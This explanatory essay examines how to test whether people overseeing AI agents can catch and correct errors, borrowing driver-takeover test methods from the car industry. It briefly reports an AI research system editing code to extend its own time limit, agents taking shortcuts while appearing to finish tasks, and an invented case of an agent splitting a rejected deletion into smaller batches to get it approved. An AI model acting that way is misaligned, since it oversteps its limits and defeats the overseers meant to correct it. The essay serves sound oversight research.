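# Measuring whether human overseers can really catch and correct AI errors

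## The claim that a human can override the system, and how carmakers came to test it

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person, the overseer, watches what the system does and steps in when it goes wrong. Developers, employers and lawmakers rely on it as a safeguard, sometimes as the last one. An override is any act by which the overseer stops, rejects or corrects something the system has produced or done, such as pressing a stop button, refusing a permission request, rewriting a paragraph or sending a code change back. Experiments can test whether overseers notice and correct errors in time and often enough. The car industry has had an agreed procedure for such experiments since the 2000s, because the driver of a partly self-driving car is also an overseer.

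### Being allowed to override and being able to

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025, according to the release notes in *ChatGPT agent* (2025). The product does research on the web, fills in forms and edits spreadsheets for the user. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, told users "you're always in control". The agent asks permission before taking consequential actions, and the user can interrupt it, take over its browser or stop the task at any point. Some laws require human oversight, including Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), is partly a response to such laws.

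All the controls OpenAI lists are permissions. They establish that the software will obey if the user acts, but not that the user will know there is a reason to act. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, quote the OpenAI assurance and object that a pause button doesn't help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. Gaube and colleagues say an overseer needs both the understanding to see that action is called for and enough causal influence to carry it out. They warn that an organisation creates an illusion of control when it gives people the responsibility without that power.

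For testing, it helps to divide the ability to override a system into four steps. To prevent harm, the overseer has to see the error, recognise it as an error, choose the right response and complete it in time. Any of these steps can fail on its own.

An overseer can't notice an error that never comes into view. An agent may alter a file that the user has no reason to open. Drivers can miss problems for the same reason. In a study of automated lane centering, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) pointed out that the automation may have been compensating for a loss of tyre grip, or for a fault that pulls the car to one side, without the driver knowing.

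It is harder to ensure that overseers recognize an error, because the evidence can look fine even when they can see it. In Passi and Singh's fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory, agents appeared to have finished a scientific task, but closer review showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Passi and Singh also recount a test of The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI built to automate research. When an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of shortening the run. A reviewer who did not know that the system was supposed to obey the limit could approve that edit as routine maintenance.

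An overseer who recognises an error can still respond to it wrongly. NHTSA describes a driver at motorway speed trying to work out from the instrument panel icons which automated functions are still working. Similarly, the user of an AI agent may stop it partway through a series of changes and leave the data in a worse state than if the agent had never started or had been allowed to finish.

The last limit is time. NHTSA cites simulator studies in which less than an hour of automated driving slowed drivers' braking responses by 0.8 to 1.5 seconds, and other work finding that drivers take around 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. To be useful, a correct response must come within the intervention window, which runs from the first moment an error can be seen to the last moment an override can still prevent the harm.

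Losses compound across the four steps. If 95 of every 100 overseers who reach each step complete it, only about 81 in 100 complete the override (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). Passi and Singh divide oversight differently, into knowledge, observation, control and intervention, which are conditions that builders and employers have to supply. Because the four steps are things the overseer does, a tester can watch for each one and see where an attempt failed. No standard prescribes this sequence; it is an inference from how oversight fails in cars and in AI.

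### How a driver's skill lowers the safety requirements

Car engineers had a practical reason to quantify this. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, is a voluntary international standard for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. The current edition was published in 2018. Engineers who follow it list the ways a malfunction could endanger people, then rate each hazard in each relevant driving situation on three scales.

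Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and expresses how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, regardless of how often the malfunction occurs. Controllability is the ability of the people involved, chiefly the driver but also passengers and passers-by, to avoid the harm by reacting in time. The classes below use the labels from the standard's own table, which NHTSA reprints. The percentages that practitioners attach to these labels come from the standard's explanatory annex, not the table.

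| Class | Label | Share of people who would avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No figure; in effect everyone |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

The share in the right-hand column is the controllability level. The 81 percent in the example above would fall in C3, even though 95 percent of overseers succeeded at each step.

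Together the three ratings yield an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Below A stands QM, for quality management, which means that the maker's ordinary quality procedures suffice. For hazards of the highest severity, S3, the standard's grid looks like this:

| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 (very low) | QM | QM | A |
| E2 (low) | QM | A | B |
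| E3 (medium) | A | B | C |
| E4 (high) | B | C | D |

Each move to a better controllability class lowers the requirement by one level, until it reaches QM. At the ASIL D level, the hardware must fail less than once in a hundred million operating hours, according to *Objective Controllability Assessment for Unintended ADAS Reactions* (Weitzel, 2013).

Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, works through a case. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. A driver leaves the motorway on a tightly curved ramp with the system still on, the forward radar cannot cope with the curve, and the car may run into the vehicle ahead. People could die, so the severity is S3. Exit ramps make up a small part of driving, so the exposure is E2. The standard's examples put the unavailability of a driver assistance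 system at C0 or C1, on the view that nearly any driver will simply brake. The outcome is QM: a potentially fatal hazard has become, for this situation, a matter of routine quality control. Had the engineers rated the same hazard C3, the grid would have demanded ASIL B. (The final rating of a hazard follows its worst situation, so other scenarios could still raise it.)

The radar and software are the same in both outcomes; only the assumption about drivers differs, and it has taken the place of engineering work. If the assumption is wrong, the car has neither the competent driver nor the more dependable system. Van Eikema Hommes found it unclear what evidence supported the C0 or C1 rating, and pointed to cockpit automation, where sharing control between pilots and machines has repeatedly caused trouble. She argued that a sound rating needs extensive tests, with valid sampling and realistic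 conditions. Without them, the most conservative course is to rate the hazard on severity alone. DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidance on airborne software, does this and gives no credit for the pilot's ability to recover from a failure. A developer who chooses to credit the human must show that the credit is deserved. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer who tolerates a higher error rate in an agent because users can stop it, though AI developers have no ASIL table to make the trade-off visible.

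### The RESPONSE 3 Code of Practice

The standard defines the classes, but the best-known method for showing that a car belongs in one of them came from a series of European research projects. According to *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021), driver assistance systems looked promising for road safety at the end of the 1990s, but technical limits and fear of liability kept them off the market. Three successive projects named RESPONSE took up the problem. The first proposed a code of practice, the second worked out the requirements, and RESPONSE 3, which the European Commission co-funded, wrote the text by October 2006. ACEA, the European carmakers' association, released the current version in August 2009.

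Before that, manufacturers had no clear targets for how drivers and assistance systems should interact, according to *Code of practice for developing advance driver assistance systems*, a summary of the project's final report. The Code set voluntary ones. RESPONSE 3's *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), on advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS), states the legal motive explicitly. Under European product liability law as the consortium quotes it, a product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect, given, among other things, how the maker presents it and how it can reasonably be expected to be used. A company that had followed the Code could argue in court that it had worked to the state of the art. The part about presentation puts some legal pressure on any firm that tells its customers they are always in control.

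RESPONSE 3 accepts three ways of giving the final proof of controllability. An interdisciplinary panel of experts can judge it, the development team can recommend sign-off directly, or the company can run a test with "naive subjects", ordinary drivers with no special knowledge of the system. Only the test produces new evidence about how drivers behave. In the Code's example, as Weitzel reports it, 20 ordinary drivers each meet the fault. The pass criterion is whether the driver's reaction avoids the crash, and all 20 must succeed. That result supports a controllability level of at least 85 percent with 95 percent confidence, which the Code accepts as sufficient for C2, although the class nominally begins at 90 percent.

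A company would need to test about 300 drivers without one failure to demonstrate C1 in the same way, so engineers commonly rely on expert judgment to tell C1 from C2, as Weitzel observes. The claims that lower the requirements most therefore have the least experimental support.

### What carries over to AI oversight

The driver test is established practice in the car industry. No published standard appears to extend it to AI agents, and what follows about applying the test to agents is inference.

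The closest road-vehicle equivalent of an AI agent is a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed while the driver must watch and be ready to take over at once. Like an agent's user, the driver is responsible for the result but can easily stop paying attention, because the system works well for long stretches. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that the standard's definitions assume an attentive driver. Automation reduces that attention, and Monkhouse (2022) argues in *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes* that it challenges the whole idea of human control as a primary basis for reducing hazards. To account for this, NHTSA's analysts rated Level 2 systems once with an engaged driver and once with a disengaged one, whose inattention they treated as foreseeable misuse. Disengagement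 can raise the required integrity level. A claim about AI oversight could likewise specify how attentive the overseer must be for it to hold. Passi and Singh expect the difference between engaged and disengaged users to matter more as agents improve, because highly reliable agents make users complacent.

When a car brakes or steers wrongly, the driver feels it and usually sees the danger coming, and the whole event is over in seconds. An error in an AI system's output gives no physical signal. It may be a wrong figure in a fluent paragraph that sits in a shared document for days while several people read past it. The intervention window in a car opens when the driver can perceive the danger and closes when no manoeuvre can avoid the crash. For AI work, the window can stay open for weeks, as with the slower forms of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe, in which people look for patterns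 across many decisions. It can also close before anyone has looked, as when an agent deletes a file or sends a payment. Reaction time is central to the driver test, but in AI oversight it is often a smaller problem than seeing the error and recognising it.

The typical AI error is also not a malfunction in the sense of ISO 26262, the car standard, which covers systems that fail to behave as designed and leaves out their normal performance. A language model that invents a reference is running as built. Car engineers face the same problem when a sensor misreads a scene while working within specification. Weitzel argues that the driver test should be used there too, because the driver's situation is much the same whatever the cause. RESPONSE 3 likewise included system limits and foreseeable misuse in the Code's scope, alongside defects, which makes the Code a better model for AI on this point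 than the standard it supports.

Whether a controllability level is good enough for AI oversight depends on how often the AI makes errors. The ratings C1 and C2 belong to a scheme in which engineering keeps dangerous faults rare, so most drivers will never meet the one under test. Passi and Singh, however, call failure a normal part of agentic systems. An overseer who meets one serious error every working day and catches 90 percent of them lets one through about every two weeks. The 90 percent that earns a car a C2 could therefore be quite inadequate for an agent.

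Finally, the right answer in the driver test is obvious, since everybody agrees that the car should not hit the obstacle. Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, where a person takes over from a failing system, from error detection, where the person must find the wrong outputs, and from the even harder task of correcting those outputs while leaving the good ones alone. The driver test mostly examines handover. People who supervise agents or review AI-written code face the harder tasks, and even a competent reviewer can be unsure whether there is an error. The tester has to settle that beforehand by planting an error whose correct response is known.

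## A driver test from start to finish

On a test track, the planted error can be an obstacle that the car will not avoid by itself. Wiggerich (2023), in *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments*, tested 39 drivers this way. Wiggerich works at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and wanted a procedure that consumer organisations and approval authorities could apply to any Level 2 system. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, had graded such systems in 2018 and 2020, but its experts judged design features such as display icons and did not measure how drivers behaved. Wiggerich's study applies the 20-driver method of the RESPONSE 3 Code and adds a comparison group. The design is simple enough to serve as a model for testing other kinds of overseer.

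### The set-up and what each part is for

Twenty participants used Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, in a 2020 Model 3, and the other 19 drove the same car by hand. Wiggerich assigned people to the groups at random to avoid self-selection. The participants were between 19 and 68 years old and had no practical experience with systems such as adaptive cruise control or lane centering, which made them the naive subjects that the Code calls for. The results therefore describe first-time users, and an owner with a year's practice might do better or worse.

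The staff hid the study's purpose by telling participants that they would try out a new vehicle and assess its use and comfort, because someone who knows that a study is about emergencies will watch for one. Participants then read an excerpt from the user manual. The Autopilot group's excerpt told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, pay attention and intervene immediately when the system reached a limit, because they remained fully responsible. This makes the test fair to the manufacturer, since a driver's failure to react can't be blamed on missing instructions.

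Participants then drove 14 laps of a 1.6-kilometre circuit behind a lead car with a professional driver, which took about 30 minutes. The Autopilot group set their speed to 60 km/h and used the system as much as they could, while an experimenter watched from the passenger seat. The long stretch without faults is probably the most important part of the design, because it reproduces how people come to rely on automation. After half an hour of smooth driving, drivers have some experience of their own to weigh against the warning in the manual.

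Meanwhile another experimenter was waiting near a tent that hid a crash target, so that drivers would not see it during the 14 laps and guess what was coming. After the last lap the experimenter placed the target in the middle of the lane. The lead car approached it at 60 km/h and swerved into the left lane about 15 metres, or one second, before impact. Autopilot could not avoid the target by itself, so the driver had to brake or steer into the left lane. If the driver reacted too late, the car issued a collision warning and began emergency braking, but not soon enough to prevent a crash.

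This was a surprise fault, which testers plant without warning the participant, who has met nothing like it earlier in the test. The word "fault" is used loosely here, because the Tesla had reached a limit of its design and nothing in it had broken. Each participant met only one, at the end, because a driver who has just dodged an obstacle will be looking out for the next. The event resembles real crashes. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes one from December 2022, in which a car's active Level 2 system gave no warning before the car ran into an engineering vehicle at roadworks on a well-lit urban expressway.

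Participants had more time to intervene than the late swerve suggests. The track curved before the straight, so they could glimpse the target before they closed up behind the lead car. Wiggerich says this first glimpse came ten seconds or more before impact in one passage, and roughly five to ten seconds before in another. Either would give an alert driver ample time to slow down.

### Three criteria and a verdict

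Wiggerich set three criteria, and a group that missed any one of them failed the scenario. The first, that nobody crashes, comes from the Code, and the other two follow earlier driving research. The second uses time to collision, the number of seconds until the car would hit the target if it kept its speed and course. The lowest value during the event shows how close a driver came to crashing. The third is a safety rating by the experimenter in the passenger seat.

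| Criterion | Autopilot (20 drivers) | Manual (19 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Every driver avoids the target | Failed: 3 collisions | Passed: no collisions |
| The group's average lowest time to collision is above 1 second | Passed: 1.26 seconds | Passed: 3.79 seconds |
| Every driver's reaction scores below 7 on an 11-point danger scale | Failed: 4 drivers scored too high | Passed: no driver did |

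The Autopilot group's one pass is misleading because a single driver raised the average. That driver's lowest time to collision was 6.3 seconds, while half of the group had one under one second. The average for the other 19 drivers was about 0.99 seconds, which would have been a fail. Wiggerich suggests using the median or the lowest quarter of the group instead. But one driver's wide margin doesn't make another driver any safer, so a pass criterion should judge each participant separately. The safety rating was given to each driver separately, but the rater knew which drivers were using Autopilot. A second rater, who worked from video, largely agreed with the first (a correlation of .71).

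The difference in collisions between the groups, three against none, isn't statistically significant. Wiggerich's test gave p = .079, above the customary threshold of .05. To see why, suppose that three of the 39 drivers would have crashed whichever group they joined. Random assignment would still have put all three in the Autopilot group about one time in eight. (This is more than .079 because Wiggerich used a chi-squared test, which is only approximate with such small counts.) The evidence that Autopilot drivers had less margin is much stronger. Their average time to collision was 2.5 seconds shorter, with p below .001.

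The pass rule does not depend on the comparison, because it applies only to the Autopilot group. It requires all 20 drivers to succeed, and only 17 did. Seventeen out of 20 is exactly 85 percent, the controllability level at stake, but a sample this small that only just reaches that level is weak evidence that the whole population does. The system fails because nobody has shown that drivers can control it, although the test did not show that they can't. A significance test reverses the burden of proof by presuming that the system does no harm until the data show otherwise, so a manufacturer could get a reassuring result just by testing very few people.

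### What the manual drivers add

The manual group shows that drivers could avoid the target, which a manufacturer might otherwise dispute. None of the 19 manual drivers crashed or came within a second of crashing, and the experimenter rated all their reactions as good. Many slowed down and dropped back when the target first came into view, and some changed lane before the lead car did. Most Autopilot drivers instead waited for the system to deal with the situation or to warn them.

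A failure count is hard to interpret without such a baseline. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023) reports a simulator study in which none of 32 Level 2 drivers stayed in lane when the system reached its limit in a bend. The count alone does not show whether automation had slowed these drivers' reactions or whether the time was too short for anyone. A manual group would not settle this, because people who steer for themselves never experience a steering system failure. One could instead test Level 2 drivers who know that the fault is coming, though this is an inference, not established automotive practice.

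Wiggerich's comparison is also flawed, because it didn't control for following distance. The experimenters preset Autopilot to its shortest following distance, and no participant changed it, though they could. Manual drivers kept their usual gap. Some of the difference in time to collision may therefore come from the gap rather than the drivers' readiness. Wiggerich suspects that the controls discouraged caution, since dropping back meant pressing a button several times or touching the brake, which switched the assistance off. If so, the short gap is part of how people use the system and belonged in the test. A version with equal gaps in both groups would separate the effect of the gap from that of readiness.

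Comparing one system with another avoids the problem of finding a manual equivalent. Wiggerich's *Bewertung der Sicherheit der Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion von Level 2 Systemen*, a summary of a dissertation on the safety of such systems, describes an earlier track study with the same swerving lead car. Forty drivers used either a Tesla or a Mercedes whose system made them steer more often. Two Tesla drivers hit the target and no Mercedes driver did. Similarly, in a simulator study with 56 drivers, people whose system steered reliably without them intervened later than people whose system dropped out more often. The 39-driver test partly repeated the Tesla condition, and because collisions occurred both times, bad luck is a less likely explanation.

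Wiggerich proposes the whole procedure for consumer testing and vehicle approval, but it does not have the same standing as the Code's 20-driver rule. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Dutch infrastructure ministry was still considering whether approval should cover the interaction between driver and system.

### Drivers who were watching and still crashed

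All 39 of Wiggerich's drivers had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel when the test event began, so equipment that monitors gaze and grip would not have flagged the three who crashed.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) had already reported this pattern in three test-track experiments. The 106 participants were Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve developing driving automation. Each supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly behind a lead car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the lead car swerved around an inflatable car or a full garbage bag. Participants had been able to see the object in a curve 14 seconds before they reached it, but the lead car then hid it again until swerving.

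In one experiment, 30 drivers received only brief instructions, and the car braked for an obstacle by itself. More than a third of the drivers looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The other two experiments tested ways to fix this. Their 76 drivers got reminders when they looked away for too long, and the car no longer braked for the obstacle. Sixty of them also took a 30-minute training course, which explained that the car did not detect objects on the road and that the driver had to brake or steer around them. Half of those 60 also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. The reminders to look at the road raised the share of time drivers did so from 76 to 93 percent in the period from 15 to 10 seconds before the obstacle. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28 percent) crashed. Among the trained drivers, 9 of the 30 with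 hands-on-wheel reminders crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 without. Seven of those nine had their hands on the wheel. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza, 2021) likewise found that a hands-on-wheel requirement did not change how drivers responded.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to wrong expectations. In terms of the four steps of an override, most of these drivers saw the obstacle but did not recognise in time that the car was going to hit it. Of the 16 trained drivers who crashed, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One recalled thinking "no it might handle this". On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to cope at 6.2 on average, while the others rated theirs at 3.8. But they gave these ratings after the event, so drivers who crashed may have reported high trust to explain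 why they had done nothing.

There are other reasons for caution. Attention did matter somewhat. In the last five seconds, 38 percent of the trained drivers who crashed glanced away, compared with 7 percent of those who did not crash. Some participants said that this was a controlled test and that hitting the object would probably have been harmless, and two said they had chosen not to intervene. The experiments also did not include manual drivers, though Wiggerich's later result of no collisions among 19 in a very similar situation suggests that few would have crashed.

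Even allowing for these doubts, measured attention is not evidence of control. Applying this to AI is an inference, but a small one. A company that logs how long a reviewer kept a file open, or whether a user scrolled to the end before approving an action, is collecting the equivalent of gaze and grip data. It can use such logs to show that oversight was absent, but not that oversight would have worked.

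### Tests that confirm or qualify the result

Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) separated looking from acting more clearly in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*. Forty-eight people drove through a simulated town both manually and with a hands-off system. The instructions made clear that the system could not respond to hazards, and a real or apparent hazard came up about once a minute, so hazards came as little surprise. When a hazard was real, drivers looked at it equally early in both conditions, but with automation they acted between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds later, a delay that eye tracking alone would not have shown. When a pedestrian crossed from the left, manual drivers began to brake or steer about 0.6 seconds before the danger materialised, on average, and drivers with automation about 0.4 seconds after.

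Asking drivers whether they are ready is no substitute either. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University study in which users of automation overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond. The German insurers' accident research arm, UDV, found the same gap between monitoring and performance on a test track. In its *Assisted Driving Functions (L2) on rural roads* (2025), the cars issued few hands-off warnings, yet well over half of the participants made errors in the scenarios. Those errors included late reactions and leaving the lane, so the figure is not comparable with Wiggerich's count of collisions.

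Keeping hands on the wheel does help with some faults. Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) studied silent failures, in which a Level 2 system stops working properly without alerting the driver. Drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, and those with their hands off after 8.5 seconds. Every hands-on driver acted before the car drifted over the lane line. A likely reason these results differ from the Volvo experiments is that a driver can feel a steering failure through the wheel, whereas a car about to hit an obstacle feels normal until it fails to brake.

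The clearest counterexample is a BMW study, *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, in which Witt, Raisch and colleagues (2023) tested 20 drivers on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona. A safety driver in the passenger seat twice made the car drift suddenly towards the hard shoulder, first with a warning and later without one. All 20 drivers controlled both drifts, and their measured reaction times ranged from 0.4 to 1.4 seconds. Some later told interviewers that the system, not the driver, had been responsible for the driving, but they had grabbed the wheel as fast as the rest.

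Several conditions made success easier. The safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was attentive and no other vehicle was close by, and everyone had already experienced a drift before the unannounced one. Some participants steered back so hard that the safety driver helped steady the car, which a stricter pass criterion might have counted as a failure. BMW's 20 out of 20 and Tesla's 17 out of 20 therefore shouldn't be compared as estimates of how well people supervise Level 2 systems. The BMW result is evidence about how attentive drivers handle a sudden drift with free space beside the lane. It gives no reason to expect the same drivers to brake for a stationary obstacle after the car has handled everything for half an hour.

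## Turning "a human can override it" into a statement that can fail

A manufacturer could describe both BMW's test car and Wiggerich's Tesla by writing that the driver can take over at any time. No crash would contradict that sentence, and a claim is testable only if some result would prove it wrong. ISO 26262's definition of controllability goes part of the way. As Shinde and colleagues quote it, it refers to a "specified harm" and the driver's "timely reactions", so anyone who claims controllability should be able to name the harm and the time available. A fuller template looks like this:

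> In situation S, when the AI makes fault F, at least X percent of overseers of kind O, working with tools T, prevent harm H within window W.

This sentence combines what a careful driver test already specifies. No standard contains it, and extending it to AI is an inference. Wiggerich's test fills the slots as follows.

| Slot | What it fixes | Wiggerich's test |
|---|---|---|
| S | The work under way, its pace, and what overseers know beforehand | Following a lead car at up to 60 km/h after half an hour without trouble |
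| F | The exact error | The car does not avoid a stationary target by itself |
| X | The smallest acceptable share | 85 percent |
| O | The people the claim is about | Drivers with no practical experience of such systems |
| T | Everything the overseer can see and use | Wheel, pedals and a late collision warning |
| H | The harm to prevent | Hitting the target |
| W | The time in which an override still works | From the first view of the target to the last chance to brake or steer |

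A change in any slot can change the result. *How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces* (2021), a BMW paper, reuses data from an experiment in which a car prompted drivers to take over. When the prompt included a sound, every driver had their hands on the wheel within seven seconds. When it was only visual, many took longer, some more than 20 seconds. A claim that didn't specify the tools, in this case the type of prompt, would combine the two results.

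The claim should also state what overseers know beforehand. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which a simulated car steered towards a motorcycle without warning. But the researchers had told participants that the system was still in development and might cause collisions, so the results describe forewarned drivers.

### Two cases

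Two invented cases show how to fill the slots for AI.

In case A, a firm that sells subscription software has an AI agent clean its customer database by deleting accounts that nobody has used for two years. The agent lists 1,200 accounts and asks an operations employee to approve the deletion. The agent identified unused accounts by the date of the last login, but thirty of those listed are live accounts belonging to paying customers whose software connects to the service automatically, so no person logs in. The approval screen shows the number of accounts, a summary describing them as inactive, and a link to the full list, which includes a column for the date of the last payment.

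In case B, a coding agent has written a pull request, a proposed code change that a developer reviews before it becomes part of the program. The 300-line change lets business customers download their invoices. The new code checks that the user has logged in but not that the invoice belongs to the user's company, so any customer could fetch another company's invoices by changing a number in the web address. The automated tests all pass because each one logs in as the invoice's owner. The missing check is a silent defect, an error that produces no failed test, warning or other visible sign.

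### Listing the faults and choosing which to test

Carmakers have an established routine for choosing test situations. RESPONSE 3 has engineers collect driving situations, then narrow them to those where controllability matters. Its Code also describes three general methods for finding faults. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers go through a process step by step, using guide words such as "no", "more" and "early" to consider how each step could deviate and what would follow. In failure modes and effects analysis, they examine how each component could fail. In fault tree analysis, they start from the harm and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

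For an AI system, the easiest place to start is the record of what has already gone wrong. In case A that means deletions that staff had to reverse and complaints from customers who lost access. In case B it means security bugs that reached customers, and changes that developers later withdrew. But such records leave out errors that nobody noticed and errors that only a newer model makes. Known failure types fill some of the gap, such as the shortcuts and misaligned data that Passi and Singh observed in laboratory agents. The guide words help to find the rest. Applied to the database agent, they might give this list:

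| Guide word | Fault | If the overseer misses it | Test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The agent reports success but deletes nothing | Someone runs the job again | No, the harm is small |
| More | The agent tries to delete every account | The database blocks very large deletions | No, an automatic limit stops it |
| As well as | The list includes 30 live accounts | Paying customers lose their data | Yes |
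| Early | The list includes records that the law says the firm must still keep | The firm breaks the law | Yes, as a separate claim |

The faults worth testing are those that could do serious harm and that only the overseer could stop. A fault tree for case B shows how to identify them. Customers can see each other's invoices only if the code lacks the check, the tests never try another customer's login, and the reviewer misses the gap. The first two conditions already hold, so only the reviewer could prevent the exposure.

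Before running the test, the tester should confirm that the fault leads to harm if nobody acts, as with the motorcycle in the simulator, and that the overseer's tools contain enough evidence to reveal the fault. If the account list in case A had no payment column and staff had no other way to look up payments, nobody could catch the error, and the firm would need to improve the screen before running the test.

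A realistic fault can still be too easy to catch. Suppose an overseer in case A opens ten of 1,200 accounts at random. If 30 of the 1,200 are live, the chance that at least one of the ten is live is about 22 percent (1 − 0.975¹⁰). If 300 are live, the chance is about 94 percent. Both are the same type of fault, but a firm that planted the second version would learn very little about how its staff handle the first. It is safer to plant the least conspicuous version that could plausibly occur and still do serious harm.

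Success at catching one fault doesn't show that overseers will catch another, in code review or in cars. A password written into the code is visible on the screen, but the reviewer in case B has to notice that something is missing. Averages can hide this difference. If every overseer catches nine easy faults and only 40 percent catch a tenth, the average detection rate is 94 percent. Each fault therefore needs a separate claim and result.

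### Measuring the intervention window

On a test track, engineers can calculate the window from speed and distance, but they must decide when it starts. In Wiggerich's test, it lasts about one second if it starts when the lead car swerves, and several times longer if it starts when the target first comes into view. The BMW team measured the time from when the car began to move sideways until the driver's hands reached the wheel, and until the first steering input. They read both times from video in steps of 17 milliseconds.

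For AI, the tester can find the window by experiment. The tester first runs the fault in a copy of the system with nobody intervening, and notes when evidence of the error first appears and when the harm becomes final. The tester then repeats the run, overriding a little later each time, until the override no longer prevents the harm. The window ends at the last override that works. This procedure is inferred from the car tests. It would reveal delays that a product description may not mention, such as the time an agent takes to finish its current step after the user presses stop.

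The end of the window also depends on the harm. Suppose the firm in case A could restore deleted accounts for 30 days. The overseer would then have 30 days to prevent permanent loss of data, provided that something prompted a second look, but only seconds after approval to prevent customers from losing access to the service. Assume instead that the firm cannot restore the accounts. The agent waits for an answer, so the window stays open until the overseer approves the request. In case B, assume that code goes live automatically as soon as the reviewer merges it into the program. A later fix would stop further downloads but could not recall invoices that strangers had already copied, so the window closes at the merge.

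An agent that does not wait for approval can act faster than its overseer can review. Suppose an agent writes 50 words of activity log per second and the overseer reads four. An error one minute into the run is 3,000 words into the log, so an overseer who reads without pausing reaches it twelve and a half minutes into the run. If the firm can undo the action only within ten minutes, this is too late, and the arithmetic alone shows that the claim "a human can override it" is false. The firm could lengthen the undo period or make the agent stop and ask before consequential actions.

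### What counts as preventing the harm

An overseer should pass the test only if they prevent the harm. In car research, *Simulation-Based Application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (2025) treats a situation as controllable only if the driver takes over without a hazard resulting, so a driver who grabs the wheel and oversteers into danger has failed. Gaube and colleagues apply the same standard to AI, defining effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

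The outcome still needs exact wording. In the study by Witt and colleagues, several drivers crossed the lane marking with one wheel before steering back, but the shoulder was clear and nobody was in danger. Those drivers failed if the harm is defined as leaving the lane, but passed if it is defined as a collision. This is why the RESPONSE 3 Code, as Wiggerich reports, recommends criteria specific to the situation and the system.

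Testers may be tempted to record something easier to observe. In case A, one overseer might scroll through the full list for two minutes and still approve the deletion. Another might also approve it and say afterwards that the number had seemed high, though hindsight may have influenced that memory. In case B, a reviewer might leave a relevant comment asking whether the code handles permissions, but approve the change without waiting for an answer, so the defect still goes live.

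Rejecting the output for the wrong reason is harder to judge. In a car the reason hardly matters, because steering back in time ends the danger. But an AI often resubmits a rejected output in another form. Suppose the overseer in case A refuses the request only because 1,200 deletions seem too many for one batch. The agent then splits the list into six batches of 200, the overseer approves them all, and the agent deletes the live accounts anyway.

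A test should therefore continue until the agent has completed or abandoned the task, and the tester should judge the final state of the database. If that is impractical, the tester can require the overseer to name the fault, which in case B means pointing out that the code never checks who owns the invoice. Someone who rejects everything would still pass, so the tester also has to count false overrides (overrides of correct outputs).

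Some tests have several criteria, and a participant may meet only some of them. *How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces* describes two ways to score such tests. The cautious option fails anyone who misses even one criterion. The paper's preferred option treats each criterion as a separate test with its own count of failures. In its example, 45 people face five criteria, and at most two may fail each one. If different people failed each criterion, the system could pass even though ten of the 45, or 22 percent, had failed something. If missing any one criterion means serious harm occurs, the cautious option is the right one.

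### Choosing the overseers

A result applies only to the kind of people tested. The 48 drivers in *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a study of silent failures, had held a licence for at least two years and driven at least 5,000 kilometres in the past year. They also owned a car with automated driving features or said they were familiar with such features. They were 23 to 42 years old, and the researchers recruited them through online postings and campus mailing lists. The paper describes them as active urban drivers likely to adopt Level 2 systems early. Their results would not support a claim about Wiggerich's first-time users, some of whom were much older.

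An employer can list everyone who will do the job and draw test participants at random, which a carmaker can't do with its future drivers. The list should include newcomers, contractors and the night shift. Drawing from it avoids relying on volunteers, who may be unusually keen, or on the agent's developers, who know too much about how it fails. Participants should have the job's normal training and no extra briefing for the test.

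They also need their normal workload during the test. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gave people with a background in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. If the operations staff in case A handle 40 approval requests in a shift, a test that presents one request in a quiet room doesn't measure how well they catch errors at their usual workload.

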